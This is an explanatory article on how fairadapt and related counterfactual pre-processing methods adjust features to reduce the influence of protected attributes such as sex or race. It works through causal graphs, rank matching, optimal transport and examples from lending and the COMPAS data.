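# Counterfactual adjustment of features before training: how fairadapt and similar fairness methods work and what they assume

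## What problem does adjusting the features try to solve?

Counterfactual adjustment of features is a way to limit how much a characteristic such as sex or race influences a statistical model's predictions by changing the data rather than the model. For each person, an analyst estimates what the recorded features, such as salary or test scores, would have been if that person had belonged to another group, then trains and runs the model on those estimates. The best-known method of this kind is fairadapt, by the statisticians Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen of ETH Zürich.

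Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, use the example of a lender who wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan from the applicant's education and current salary. Sex is the protected attribute, meaning the characteristic whose influence on decisions the lender wants to limit. Suppose the lender therefore leaves sex out of the model. But sex also influences education and salary. If women earn less than men with the same schooling, a model that gives higher scores to higher earners will give women lower scores on average, even though sex is not one of its inputs.

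### Why deleting the attribute fails

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call the lender's policy "fairness through unawareness", under which an algorithm is fair if it doesn't explicitly use the protected attribute. The more features a model uses, the harder it is to see how much information about that attribute remains, and usually more of it does. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States correlate slightly with being female. One such clue is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but the many clues in a browsing history can together identify it with high accuracy. A model trained without the sex column can then infer sex from the other columns and end up computing essentially the same function as it would with that column.

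Deleting the protected attribute can even create a disparity where none existed. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer who predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. Aggressive driving, which nobody measures, causes both accidents and the preference. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than other people do, though they drive no more aggressively. In an invented numerical example, let the preference be X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness, which has variance 1 and is independent of A. Accident risk is U, so its true average is the same in both groups. A linear regression on both X and A recovers U exactly, as X − A, and predicts the same average risk for both groups. A regression on X alone can't subtract A. With groups of equal size, its slope is 0.8, so it predicts an average risk 0.8 higher for the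 group that likes red cars more.

Something like this happens with real loans. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender and finds that the lender's model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Including gender and race in the model would have corrected both errors, which would have helped women and hurt Black applicants. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, similarly concludes that collecting protected attributes may reduce discrimination and raise profits. That conclusion comes from a simulation. The team trained models on data from the lender Home Credit and mimicked the approvals a firm would make under different countries' laws, as a co-author explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can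 Worsen AI Bias*.

Many lenders have no data on protected attributes such as sex. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point to privacy law, rules that keep creditors from collecting such data, and applicants who prefer not to answer. These lenders cannot directly use feature adjustment, because estimating what a woman's salary would have been as a man requires knowing that she is a woman.

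The loan studies are mainly about accuracy, but feature adjustment addresses a different problem. Even if the lender's model is perfectly accurate for both sexes, women may still get fewer loans because they earn less, and they may earn less because employers underpay them. Adding sex to the model doesn't correct that disadvantage, and may even make the model pass it on more effectively.

A lender who wants a different result can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing, which includes feature adjustment, changes the data and so affects any model trained on them. In-processing adds a fairness requirement to the training objective, so that training balances fairness against accuracy. Post-processing changes a finished model's outputs, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group.

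### What should the predictions satisfy?

Most proposals compare groups. Write Y for the actual outcome (1 if the applicant repays), Ŷ for the prediction, ⊥ for "is statistically independent of" and | for "given". Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024), in *fairadapt*, list the three most common criteria:

- Demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ A. Predictions are independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), so the lender approves the same share of men as of women.
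- Equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves the same share of men as of women, and likewise among applicants who would default.
- Calibration, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among applicants with the same prediction, men and women repay at the same rate. (A stricter version also asks that a score of 0.8 mean an 80% repayment rate, but relabelling the scores is enough to get from one version to the other.)

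When repayment rates differ between the groups, a lender generally cannot satisfy any two of these criteria at once, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose that 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay. The lender can satisfy equalized odds by approving, in both groups, 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The lender then approves 78% of the men and 66% of the women, which violates demographic parity. Among those approved, 92% of the men and 82% of the women repay, which violates calibration.

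*Classification* contains the general proofs. Demographic parity and calibration conflict because, if men and women with the same score repaid at the same rate and both sexes had the same distribution of scores, their overall repayment rates would have to be equal, and by assumption they are not. For a yes-or-no outcome, the other two pairs also conflict, except in degenerate cases such as a predictor that never errs or one that carries no information about repayment. Plečko and Meinshausen describe such a conflict in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend after release. Critics faulted it for violating equalized odds, and the company behind it replied that it was calibrated.

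All three criteria can also miss what people object to, because they depend only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, that is, on how often each combination of values occurs. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prove that no criterion of this type can determine in general whether the protected attribute influences the prediction by an objectionable route. An objectionable causal process and a harmless one can produce exactly the same data, so the lender has to make assumptions about what causes what to tell them apart.

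### The lender's causal graph

A causal graph is a way of writing such assumptions down. It is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The lender's graph has four variables: sex (A), education (E), salary (S) and repayment (Y). Its arrows are

A → E, A → S, E → S, A → Y, E → Y, S → Y.

Sex therefore affects repayment in four ways: directly, through education, through salary, and through education and then salary. The missing arrows are also assumptions. For example, no arrow points into A, so sex is a "root" of the graph.

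A structural causal model adds to the graph a function for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term:

E = f₁(A, U₁)
S = f₂(A, E, U₂)
Y = f₃(A, E, S, U₃)

The noise terms stand for everything the lender has not recorded, such as talent, luck and family circumstances. In the basic version, they are independent of one another. A complete model also includes a probability distribution for the noise, so it determines how often each combination of values occurs.

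For a worked example, let A be 0 for men and 1 for women, and let education in years and salary in thousands follow these invented equations, with noise that averages zero:

E = 14 − A + U₁
S = 10 + 2E − 4A + U₂

The average man has 14 years of education and earns 38. The average woman has 13 years and earns 32.

In the model, observing a value differs from setting it. Anyone who observes that an applicant earns 44 can infer that the applicant probably has more schooling than average and is more likely to be a man. Setting the salary to 44, written do(S = 44), means replacing the whole equation for S with S = 44 and leaving the other equations unchanged. If an employer set everyone's pay to 44, nobody's schooling or sex would change, and salary would no longer be evidence of either.

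For sex itself, the distinction disappears because nothing in this graph causes A. The salaries of the women the lender observes have the same distribution as the salaries everyone would have under do(A = 1). Plečko and Meinshausen rely on this equivalence throughout, because it lets them use ordinary records to estimate the effects of an intervention that nobody could carry out. The equivalence can fail if a third factor influences both the protected attribute and the features.

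A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for a particular person had another variable been different. Take a woman with 15 years of education and a salary of 38. Kusner and colleagues follow the standard three-step calculation. The first step, abduction, infers her noise terms from her record. U₁ = 15 − 13 = 2, and since a woman with 15 years of education earns 36 on average, U₂ = 38 − 36 = 2. The second step, action, sets A to 0. The third, prediction, runs the equations again with the same noise terms, which gives 14 + 2 = 16 years of education and a salary of 10 + 32 + 2 = 44. Her salary is six thousand higher, with four thousand coming through the direct arrow from sex to salary and two thousand through the extra year of education. In some models the record does not determine the noise terms exactly, and abduction gives a probability distribution over their possible values.

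### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned this calculation into a criterion. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features X = x and protected attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would have received with A set to a′. Both sides condition on the same actual record, so the comparison is between a woman and herself as a man, and never between her and some man who happens to be in the data.

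Kusner and colleagues' definition holds constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute, and education and salary do depend on it. People often misread this. Wang and colleagues, for instance, gloss the definition as requiring the same loan decision for an applicant of a different race or gender provided "all other attributes remain constant". In the worked example, if the lender changes the woman's sex to male but leaves her 15 years of schooling and salary of 38 as they are, the record describes a man who earns 2 less than the average man with his schooling, although she earns 2 more than the average woman with hers. A model that ignores sex would treat the two records identically, so it would pass the misread test however it used salary.

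A model's predictions can still depend on race or sex when neither is an input. Kusner and colleagues studied survey records of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier grades. They assumed a causal model, used it to generate data with the students' race or sex altered, and compared the resulting predictions with the originals. Predictions made without race and sex as inputs still shifted when race changed, though less than predictions made with them. Changing sex moved the predictions very little, because sex hardly affected the scores in the fitted model. Like any test of this sort, the comparison assumes that the causal model is true.

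A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. In the lender's graph, only the noise terms qualify. Giving everyone the same score would also satisfy the criterion, but it would be useless. Kusner and colleagues estimate the noise terms and predict from those. Feature adjustment also satisfies the criterion, but it keeps the features in their ordinary units. It chooses a baseline group and moves everyone else's features to that group's distributions. With men as the baseline, the woman's record becomes 16 years and 44. Had she been a man, her record would already have had those values and needed no adjustment, so any model would give her the same prediction in both cases. The fairadapt method estimates these values without known equations, by matching a person's rank within one group to the same rank in the other.

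Not everybody will want a criterion this demanding. In the lender's graph, sex affects repayment itself, so even a perfect forecast of who will repay violates counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues accept this because the effect may come from penalties people face for things outside their control. A lender who removes every effect of sex from the features also gets demographic parity, along with its conflicts with the other two group criteria.

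### Where the method came from

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in March 2017. That June, Kilbertus and colleagues independently introduced "resolving variables", which are variables whose dependence on the protected attribute one judges acceptable. Plečko and Meinshausen combined the two ideas in fairadapt, which they described in a November 2019 manuscript and published in a journal in 2020. Their 2024 paper with Bennett documents a more general R package, listed on CRAN as version 1.0.0. The package allows correlated noise terms and a protected attribute that has causes of its own, and it can quantify the uncertainty of its estimates. All these versions of fairadapt require the user to supply a causal graph. *CausalPre* (2025), another pre-processing method, aims to avoid this requirement by extracting the causally fair relationships from the data.

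## How does fairadapt compute a person's adjusted features?

Fairadapt adjusts features one at a time, in causal order. For each feature, it finds a person's rank among members of their own group who have the same values for its direct causes, then looks up the value at that rank in the baseline group. This is simplest for continuous variables such as salary, where every value corresponds to exactly one rank, while categories and counts need an extra step.

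### Turning noise into a rank

In the lender's structural causal model, salary depends on sex, education and a noise term. Plečko and Meinshausen rescale each noise term to be uniform between 0 and 1. A person's noise term U is then a rank, so a woman with U = 0.84 for salary earns more than 84% of women with her education.

The rescaled model describes the data as well as the original. A cumulative distribution function gives, for each value, the share of people at or below it. Applying a continuous variable's own cumulative distribution function to it always produces a uniform variable, so a model written in ranks generates the same records as one written in thousands of dollars. But rescaling doesn't determine whether a woman would have kept her rank as a man. Fairadapt assumes that she would, and this assumption, called quantile preservation, cannot be tested with any data.

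Write pa(V) for the direct causes, or "parents", of a variable V. The model for V is

V = g_V(U, pa(V)).

The function g_V takes a rank and the values of V's direct causes, and returns the value of V at that rank among people with those causes. For salary, g_S(0.5, woman, 15 years) is the median salary of women with 15 years of education. The inverse of g_S turns a salary into a rank among people with the same causes.

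Let FT(V), for "fair transformation", be the adjusted value of V. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set FT(A) to the baseline value for everyone.
2. Leave unchanged every variable that A does not affect.
3. Visit the variables that A does affect, its "descendants", in an order that puts each one after its direct causes. For each person, find the rank U from the actual value of V and the actual values of its direct causes.
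4. Compute FT(V) = g_V(U, FT(pa(V))), and go on to the next variable.

fairadapt therefore computes the rank from the person's actual record and the new value from that rank and the adjusted direct causes. For members of the baseline group, the actual and adjusted causes are identical, so step 4 reverses step 3 and their records don't change. Some graphs allow more than one valid order, but Plečko and Meinshausen note that they all give the same result.

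### The lender's applicant, worked through

In this example, men are the baseline group and the lender knows the distributions of education and salary. The numbers are invented and differ from those in the earlier example. Years of education are normally distributed, with a mean of 14 for men and 13 for women and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Among people of the same sex and education, salary in thousands is normally distributed, with a mean of 14 + 2 × education for men and 10 + 2 × education for women, and a standard deviation of 6 for men and 5 for women.

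An applicant is a woman with 15 years of education and a salary of 45. The algorithm starts by setting sex to male, and then comes to education, whose only direct cause is sex. Her adjusted education ẽ is the value that solves

P(E ≥ 15 | woman) = P(E ≥ ẽ | man).

She is one standard deviation above the women's mean, which puts her at U = 0.84. The man at that rank is one standard deviation above the men's mean, so ẽ = 14 + 2 = 16.

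Salary comes next, and its direct causes are sex and education. The adjusted salary s̃ solves

P(S ≥ 45 | woman, E = 15) = P(S ≥ s̃ | man, E = 16).

Women with 15 years of education earn 40 on average with a standard deviation of 5, so her salary of 45 is one standard deviation above the mean and her rank is again 0.84. The two ranks match only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Men with 16 years of education earn 46 on average with a standard deviation of 6, so her adjusted salary is s̃ = 46 + 6 = 52. Her adjusted features are 16 years of education and a salary of 52.

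Her salary rises by 7. As in the earlier example, 2 comes through the extra year of education and 4 is the direct effect of sex. The remaining 1 comes from the wider spread of men's salaries, so that being one standard deviation above average adds 5 to a woman's salary and 6 to a man's.

That last part arises only because fairadapt holds her rank fixed. Carrying over the 5 thousand by which she out-earns comparable women would instead give 51. The two calculations agree when the spreads are equal and the noise is added to the rest of the equation, and fairadapt then gives the same answer as the three-step counterfactual calculation of Kusner and colleagues. When the spreads differ, the adjustment varies from woman to woman. A woman z standard deviations above the average for her education gains 6 + z, so a woman with the same education who earns 35 gains 5.

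### Why the adjusted education has to be used

If the lender computed the applicant's new salary from her original 15 years of education, the result would be too low. Men with 15 years earn 44 thousand on average, so her salary would become 50 thousand, which leaves out the 2 thousand from her added year of education. She would then be at only about the 75th percentile of men with 16 years. If the lender made the same error for all women, their adjusted salaries would average 40 thousand while men's average 42 thousand, and a model trained on the data would still score women lower.

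If the lender ignores education when ranking salaries, a flexible model could still extract some information about sex from the combination of education and salary. Suppose the lender ranks the applicant's salary among all women and replaces it with the salary at the same rank among all men. In this example that gives 52.1, which is hardly different from 52. Adjusting each column separately in this way would give women the same distribution as men in every column, but it would not change the correlation between education and salary for women, which would stay at 0.62, compared with 0.55 for men.

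Plečko and Meinshausen prove by induction that their version avoids both problems. The induction assumes that the algorithm has already given each direct cause of V the value it would have had under do(A = 0), with everyone's ranks unchanged. The structural causal model computes V under do(A = 0) by applying g_V to those values and the person's rank for V. Step 4 does the same, so FT(V) is also the value under do(A = 0). The assumption holds at the start because the algorithm sets A to 0 and A has no influence on the variables that stay unchanged. The result therefore holds for A's children, then for their children, and so on through the graph. If the graph is right and the noise terms are independent, the women's adjusted features have the same joint distribution as the men's features, including the correlation of 0.55.

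### Rank matching changes one variable as little as possible

Many other rules would also give the women's salaries the same distribution as the men's. The lender could even reverse the ranks and give the best-paid woman the salary of the worst-paid man. Plečko and Meinshausen defend rank matching partly on the ground that it changes the data least. This idea comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change.

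Let F₁ be the cumulative distribution function of a variable among women and F₀ the one among men. Rank matching sends the value x to F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)). F₁(x) is the value's rank among women, and F₀⁻¹ returns the value at that rank among men. If we measure the size of a change from x to y as |x − y|ᵖ, then for every p ≥ 1 this map has the smallest average change of all maps that turn the women's distribution into the men's, and for p > 1 it is the only map that achieves this minimum.

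An example with two women, who earn 30 and 36, and two men, who earn 38 and 42, shows why. Matching by rank moves the women up by 8 and 6. If the matches are crossed, so that the lower-paid woman gets 42 and the higher-paid woman gets 38, they move up by 12 and 2. The total distance is 14 either way, but the sum of the squared distances is 100 for rank matching and 148 for the crossed version. More generally, if each distance is raised to the power p, uncrossing two people never raises the sum when p ≥ 1 and always lowers it when p > 1. Repeatedly uncrossing pairs turns any assignment into rank matching.

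The result covers one variable at a time. At each step, fairadapt makes the smallest change that gives the variable the same distribution among women with given values of its direct causes as among men with the adjusted values. With several features, these steps do not always add up to the smallest possible change to the whole record. The smallest change may also not be the true one. For example, if an employer's discrimination changed the ranking of women's salaries as well as lowering them, the smallest change would not restore what each woman would have earned.

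### Estimating the ranks from data

A real lender doesn't know the salary distributions and has to estimate them from a table of records. The table may contain only a handful of women with exactly 15 years of education, and if salary has several direct causes, it may contain nobody with the same combination of values. Fairadapt therefore estimates g_V by quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of a variable from its direct causes, rather than the average that ordinary regression predicts.

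By default, fairadapt uses a quantile regression forest (Meinshausen 2006), which consists of 500 decision trees unless the user changes the number, each trained on a random sample of the records. Each tree repeatedly splits people by the direct causes of salary until it has sorted them into small groups, called leaves, with fairly similar salaries. The forest keeps the individual salaries in each leaf, rather than just averaging them as an ordinary forest does, so it can estimate the whole distribution of salaries for people with given causes.

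The package's source code gives the details under the heading *Quantile Engine Constructor for the Quantile Learning step*. When the protected attribute has no causes in the graph, the package grows one forest for the baseline group and another for everyone else. To rank the applicant, it collects salaries from the leaves she falls into in the women's forest. If she is in the training data, it uses only trees grown without her record, so that her own salary does not influence the salaries she is compared with. Her estimated rank is the share of the collected salaries no higher than hers. The package then runs her adjusted education of 16 years through the men's forest, collects salaries there, and returns the one at her rank.

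A woman who earns more than everyone in her comparison set gets a rank of 1, so her adjusted salary is the highest salary in the men's set, whether she was ahead by one thousand or a hundred thousand. As a side effect, the adjustment could even lower an unusually high salary.

Users can choose between two other built-in methods or supply their own. Linear quantile regression fits a separate linear equation for each of 102 percentiles. It would be exactly right in the worked example, because the men's salary at any percentile is 14 + 2 × education plus a fixed amount for that percentile, such as 0 at the median and 6 at the 84th. But separately fitted equations can cross, so that the predicted 60th percentile, for example, falls below the 50th. The other method, a neural network with one hidden layer, avoids this by estimating 100 percentiles together and keeping them in order.

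Plečko and colleagues timed the three methods on simulated university admissions data, with the same number of students in the training and test sets. The figures are averages of five runs, according to the code in *Replication script for "fairadapt"*.

| Method | 200 training students | 500 training students |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Quantile regression forest (default) | 0.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
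| Neural network | 37.7 seconds | 96.8 seconds |

The neural network is roughly a hundred times slower than the forest, which makes it impractical for large datasets. The forest is fast enough for them. In the 2020 version of their paper, Plečko and Meinshausen report that it took 23 seconds on census data for about 26,000 people.

The linear method's speed is a poor reason to prefer it when the relationships are not linear. Plečko and Meinshausen compared all three methods on simulated data with 5,000 training records, repeating each test ten times. Linear quantile regression did well when the true relationships were linear. When one feature depended on squares and products of others, it left some of the disparity between the groups, while the forest and the neural network still worked well. They recommend the forest in general, though they think the neural network may be best for small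 samples. They also warn that forests may do worse when the spread of a variable changes with its direct causes. In the worked example, the spread differs only between the sexes, which the two separate forests can handle. The adjustment would be harder if salaries also varied more among highly educated people than among others.

### Checking the fit

An analyst can test how well a method predicts percentiles, even though nobody can test the counterfactuals themselves. The package does this with the quantile loss. For an actual value x, a predicted value y and a percentile τ (0.75 for the 75th), the loss is

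ρ_τ(x, y) = τ(x − y) if x ≥ y, and (1 − τ)(y − x) if x < y.

At τ = 0.75, a prediction that is 4 too low gives a loss of 3, while one that is 4 too high gives a loss of only 1. This imbalance makes the 75th percentile the best prediction. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for each person above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for each person below it. These changes balance when a share τ of people lie below the prediction.

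Plečko and colleagues ran this check on 500 of the simulated students with threefold cross-validation. The package fits the model on two thirds of the data, measures the loss on the remaining third, and repeats this until it has tested on each third. The loss, averaged over the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, was 0.341 for educational achievement, 0.280 for the admissions test and 0.346 for the final score.

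These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because the loss depends on the variable's units and stays above zero whenever the variable has noise. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss would be about 0.345 even if the percentiles were known perfectly. The loss is more useful for comparing methods or settings on the same variable, where lower is better. Because the check stops at the 75th percentile, a good result is weak evidence that the method works well for the highest and lowest earners, for whom the forest has the fewest comparable people.

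### Fair twins

The package has a function that shows a person's original record next to the adjusted one, which Plečko and Meinshausen call the person's fair twin. Its simulated admissions data provide a simple example. *Package ‘fairadapt’* (Plečko and Bennett, 2023) describes the variables as gender, educational achievement, performance on an admissions test, and a final score for the quality of the candidate. Women are the baseline group. Gender affects achievement and the test, achievement affects the test, and both affect the score. The results for the first three students in the training data are as follows.

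| Student | Achievement | Test | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, male | 1.35 → 0.81 | 1.62 → 0.87 | 1.95 → 0.43 |
| 2, female | −1.98, unchanged | −3.12, unchanged | −2.35, unchanged |
| 3, male | 0.63 → 0.14 | 0.53 → −0.03 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

Women's final scores were on average 0.70 lower than men's before the adjustment and 0.07 lower afterwards. The difference would disappear with the right graph and exact ranks, but the package had to estimate the ranks from a limited sample.

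Individual twins can be less precise than that average suggests. The two men lose similar amounts on achievement and on the test, yet the first man's final score falls by 1.52 and the second man's by only 0.44. The first man had one of the higher scores, so the forest probably had data on few similar students. Before explaining the first man's result to him, an analyst would do well to refit the forest several times and see how much the 0.43 changes.

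Plečko and colleagues adjusted the records of US government employees from a 2018 census survey, again with women as the baseline. One 64-year-old man earned about $43,000, and his twin earns about $36,200. The twin is also 64, because sex does not affect age in the graph.

Plečko and Meinshausen also applied fairadapt to the data behind the COMPAS dispute, which record whether people in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. Race is the protected attribute and white people are the baseline group. In the assumed graph, race affects juvenile offences, and both affect the number of prior offences. The twins of five non-white men, all aged 30, show how adjusting one variable affects the next.

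| Row in the data | Juvenile felonies | Other juvenile offences | Prior offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 3 |
| 646 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 5 |
| 807 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 13 |
| 1425 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 11 |
| 1470 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 15 → 9 |

The man in row 646 has no juvenile record to adjust. His prior offences fall from 8 to 5 because white people in these data have fewer prior offences on average. The man in row 1425 starts with a similar number of prior offences to the man in row 807 but loses nine, more than twice as many. The algorithm had already reduced his two juvenile felonies to zero, so it looked up his new count among white people without juvenile felonies, who tend to have fewer prior offences.

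Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that twins can help justify a decision to the person it concerns, with statements such as "if you were white, you would have had 5 prior offences". Plečko and colleagues add that twins can help analysts choose the causal graph. If a twin looks absurd to someone who knows the field, an arrow may be missing or pointing the wrong way. But the 5 in row 646 is less definite than the quoted statement suggests. It assumes that the man would have kept his rank, and he has no single exact rank because prior offences are whole numbers and many men share his count of 8.

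## What happens with categories, outcome labels and new applicants?

The man in row 646 shares his count of 8 prior offences with many others, so his rank is a range. Suppose 70% of comparable non-white people have fewer than 8 prior offences and 76% have 8 or fewer. His rank is then somewhere between 0.70 and 0.76, and the white people at those ranks might have 4, 5 or 6 prior offences. Fairadapt picks one of these values at random. It does the same for every count and category it adjusts, including a yes-or-no outcome label.

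### Why fairadapt uses a random draw

Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate the problem using a single feature that is either 0 or 1. This could be whether someone has a university degree, with men as the baseline group. If 50% of men and 40% of women have a degree, women without one occupy the lowest 60% of the women's ranks, while men without one occupy the lowest 50% of the men's. A woman whose rank is between 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore have had a degree as a man. These women make up 10 of every 60 women without a degree, or one sixth, but we can't tell from the data which ones they are. So fairadapt gives each woman without a degree a one-sixth chance of receiving one. Everyone else keeps their value, and about half of the women have a degree in the adjusted data.

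Let q be the share of zeros in the other group and p the share in the baseline group. If q > p, each zero becomes a one with probability (q − p)/q. If q < p, each one becomes a zero with probability (p − q)/(1 − q).

Replacing the lottery with its average, so that every woman without a degree gets the value 1/6, does not work for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the lender approves exactly those applicants who have a degree. All the women with the value 1/6 look the same, so the lender must approve all of them or none. If it approves none, it accepts 40% of women and 50% of men, as it did before the adjustment. If it approves all, it accepts every woman. For numerical predictions, averaging does make the group averages equal, because 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, and Plečko and Meinshausen think it may be sensible in some regression problems. But the predictions would not satisfy demographic parity,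 because half of the men would still have a score of 0 and no woman would.

The draw gives the group the right distribution but makes individual values less accurate. Even if quantile preservation holds, only one in six of the women the draw assigns a degree would have had one as a man. For women without a degree, the drawn value is correct 72% of the time (1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6), while leaving them all without one would be correct 83% of the time.

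### Features with more than two categories

With several categories, fairadapt has to decide how many people to move from each category to each other one. Let qᵢ be the share of the other group in category i, and pⱼ the share of the baseline group in category j. As with salary, fairadapt estimates the first set of shares for people with the person's actual direct causes and the second for people with the adjusted causes. Let πᵢⱼ be the share of the other group that moves from i to j, and cᵢⱼ the cost of that move. The transport problem is to choose non-negative πᵢⱼ that minimise

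Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = qᵢ and Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = pⱼ.

The first constraint accounts for everyone in the other group, and the second makes their new distribution match the baseline. A person in category i then gets category j with probability πᵢⱼ/qᵢ.

For ordered categories, the cost of moving from category i to category j is |i − j| raised to a power greater than 1, and the solution is again rank matching. For unordered categories, the cost is 1 for any change and 0 for no change.

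The two cost functions can produce quite different adjustments. Suppose 50% of women finished their education at school, 30% at college and 20% with a postgraduate degree, while the shares for men are 30%, 40% and 30%.

| Move | Ordered cost | Unordered cost |
|---|---|---|
| School → college | 20% of women | 10% of women |
| School → postgraduate | none | 10% of women |
| College → postgraduate | 10% of women | none |
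| No change | 70% of women | 80% of women |

The unordered cost changes fewer records, but it moves some women up two levels, past women who went to college.

The unordered problem can also have many solutions. If two categories have to shrink and two have to grow, people from either shrinking category can move to either growing one, and the resulting solutions are equally optimal. A person's possible new categories can then depend on which solution the software finds.

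Solving a transport problem keeps as many people as possible in their original category, or moves them as little as possible. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) uses a simpler rule in a method that otherwise resembles fairadapt. The method fits a model of the category in the target group, uses the person's adjusted causes to predict the probability of each category, and draws a category from those probabilities, regardless of the person's original category. In the degree example, every woman would get a degree with probability one half, so about half of the women who already had one would lose it.

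### Ordering categories by their outcomes

Occupation and marital status have no natural order, but Plečko and Meinshausen often impose one. They sort the categories by the share of people in the baseline group who have the positive outcome, P(Y = 1 | V = category, A = 0), and then treat the variable as ordered. They did this with census data in which the outcome is an income above $50,000. Two occupations are then close together in the order if similar shares of their baseline-group workers earn that much, even if the work is very different.

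This ordering assumes that the categories rank the same way in the other group. That could easily be false for marital status, for example if married men earn more than single men but married women earn less than single women. Rank matching would still place married above single for women.

*Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025), by Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, handles categories without imposing an order on them. A classifier estimates the probability of each category from a person's other features, and the method transports these probabilities instead of the category itself. In German credit data, one woman borrowed to buy equipment. The classifier gave her probabilities of 11% for a car loan, 79% for equipment and 9% for other purposes. Transport to the men's distribution changed these to 16%, 70% and 15%.

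For a lender who needs a single category, the paper suggests either drawing one at random according to these probabilities or taking the most probable one. A random draw again leaves the result to chance. Taking the most probable category has the same weakness as averaging. If equipment is the most likely purpose for almost every woman, almost every woman will be assigned it, regardless of how common each purpose is among men.

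### Adjusting the outcome labels

In the lender's graph, sex also affects repayment, so fairadapt adjusts the repayment labels in the training data. Suppose a woman defaulted, and 30% of women with her actual features default but only 20% of men with her adjusted features do. Her label changes to "repaid" with probability (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3, or one third.

New applicants have no label yet, so fairadapt adjusts only their features. In the usual workflow, as Plečko and colleagues describe it, the analyst gives the package the training data and the causal graph, and it returns the adjusted training data and the fitted quantile models. The analyst then trains any predictor on the adjusted data. When an applicant arrives, the package adjusts their features with the stored quantile models, and the predictor scores the result. If the training set is small and many applicants are already waiting, the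 analyst can instead adjust both sets together, so that the applicants' features help to estimate the ranks even without labels.

Plečko and Meinshausen offer two ways to train the predictor:

- Train on the original features and original labels.
- Train on the adjusted features and adjusted labels.

The lender has to adjust new applicants' features whether the predictor was trained on original or adjusted data. A predictor trained on the original data has learned all the existing disparities, and only adjusting its inputs removes them. The lender therefore enters the woman with 15 years of education and a salary of 45 thousand as a man with 16 years and 52 thousand. If the training data were adjusted, all the training records are on the men's scale. Were the lender to enter her original record, the predictor would score her as a man with those values, and her score would be too low.

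Both options give the same average prediction if the predictor is accurate. Y(A = 0) is the outcome a person would have had under the baseline value. A predictor trained on the original data, with sex among its inputs, estimates the chance of repayment for men with given features. When the lender applies it to adjusted features, its average prediction is E[Y(A = 0)]. A predictor trained on adjusted data estimates the adjusted label, whose average is also E[Y(A = 0)]. With real data the results can differ, and Plečko and Meinshausen recommend using cross-validation to choose the option that better balances fairness and accuracy. They used adjusted data and labels in their own experiments. They warn against combining adjusted features with original labels when some variables are resolving, because the predictor can then use those variables to recover effects of sex that remain in the labels.

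Under both options, the package requires each new applicant's sex, which may conflict with laws that restrict the use of such attributes in decisions. The adjustment also depends on the sex applicants report on the form. A man with 15 years of education and a salary of 45 thousand who said he was a woman would have his salary raised to 52 thousand in the data, and a woman who said she was a man would get no adjustment.

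### The choice of baseline group

So far men have been the baseline, but the lender could instead move men's features to the women's distributions. A man with 16 years of education and a salary of 52 thousand would then be given 15 years and 45 thousand. In the worked example, adjusted salaries average 42 thousand with men as the baseline and 36 thousand with women. If the lender approved everyone with an adjusted salary above 40 thousand, it would approve about 61% of both sexes in the first case and about 27% in the second, so the parity gap is zero either way. A lender with a fixed number of loans would move the threshold, so the baseline would matter much less.

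Predictions of reoffending may have no such limit, and the choice of baseline can affect how many people a court treats as dangerous. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that using white people as the baseline for the COMPAS data leads to fewer predictions of reoffending than using Black people would.

The baseline also determines whose features depend on a random draw, because members of the baseline group keep their original records. With men as the baseline in the degree example, one sixth of the women without a degree gain one. With women as the baseline, one fifth of the men with a degree lose it. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that people might accept the randomness as a form of positive discrimination if the baseline is the advantaged group. Men seem less likely to accept losing degrees at random when women are the baseline.

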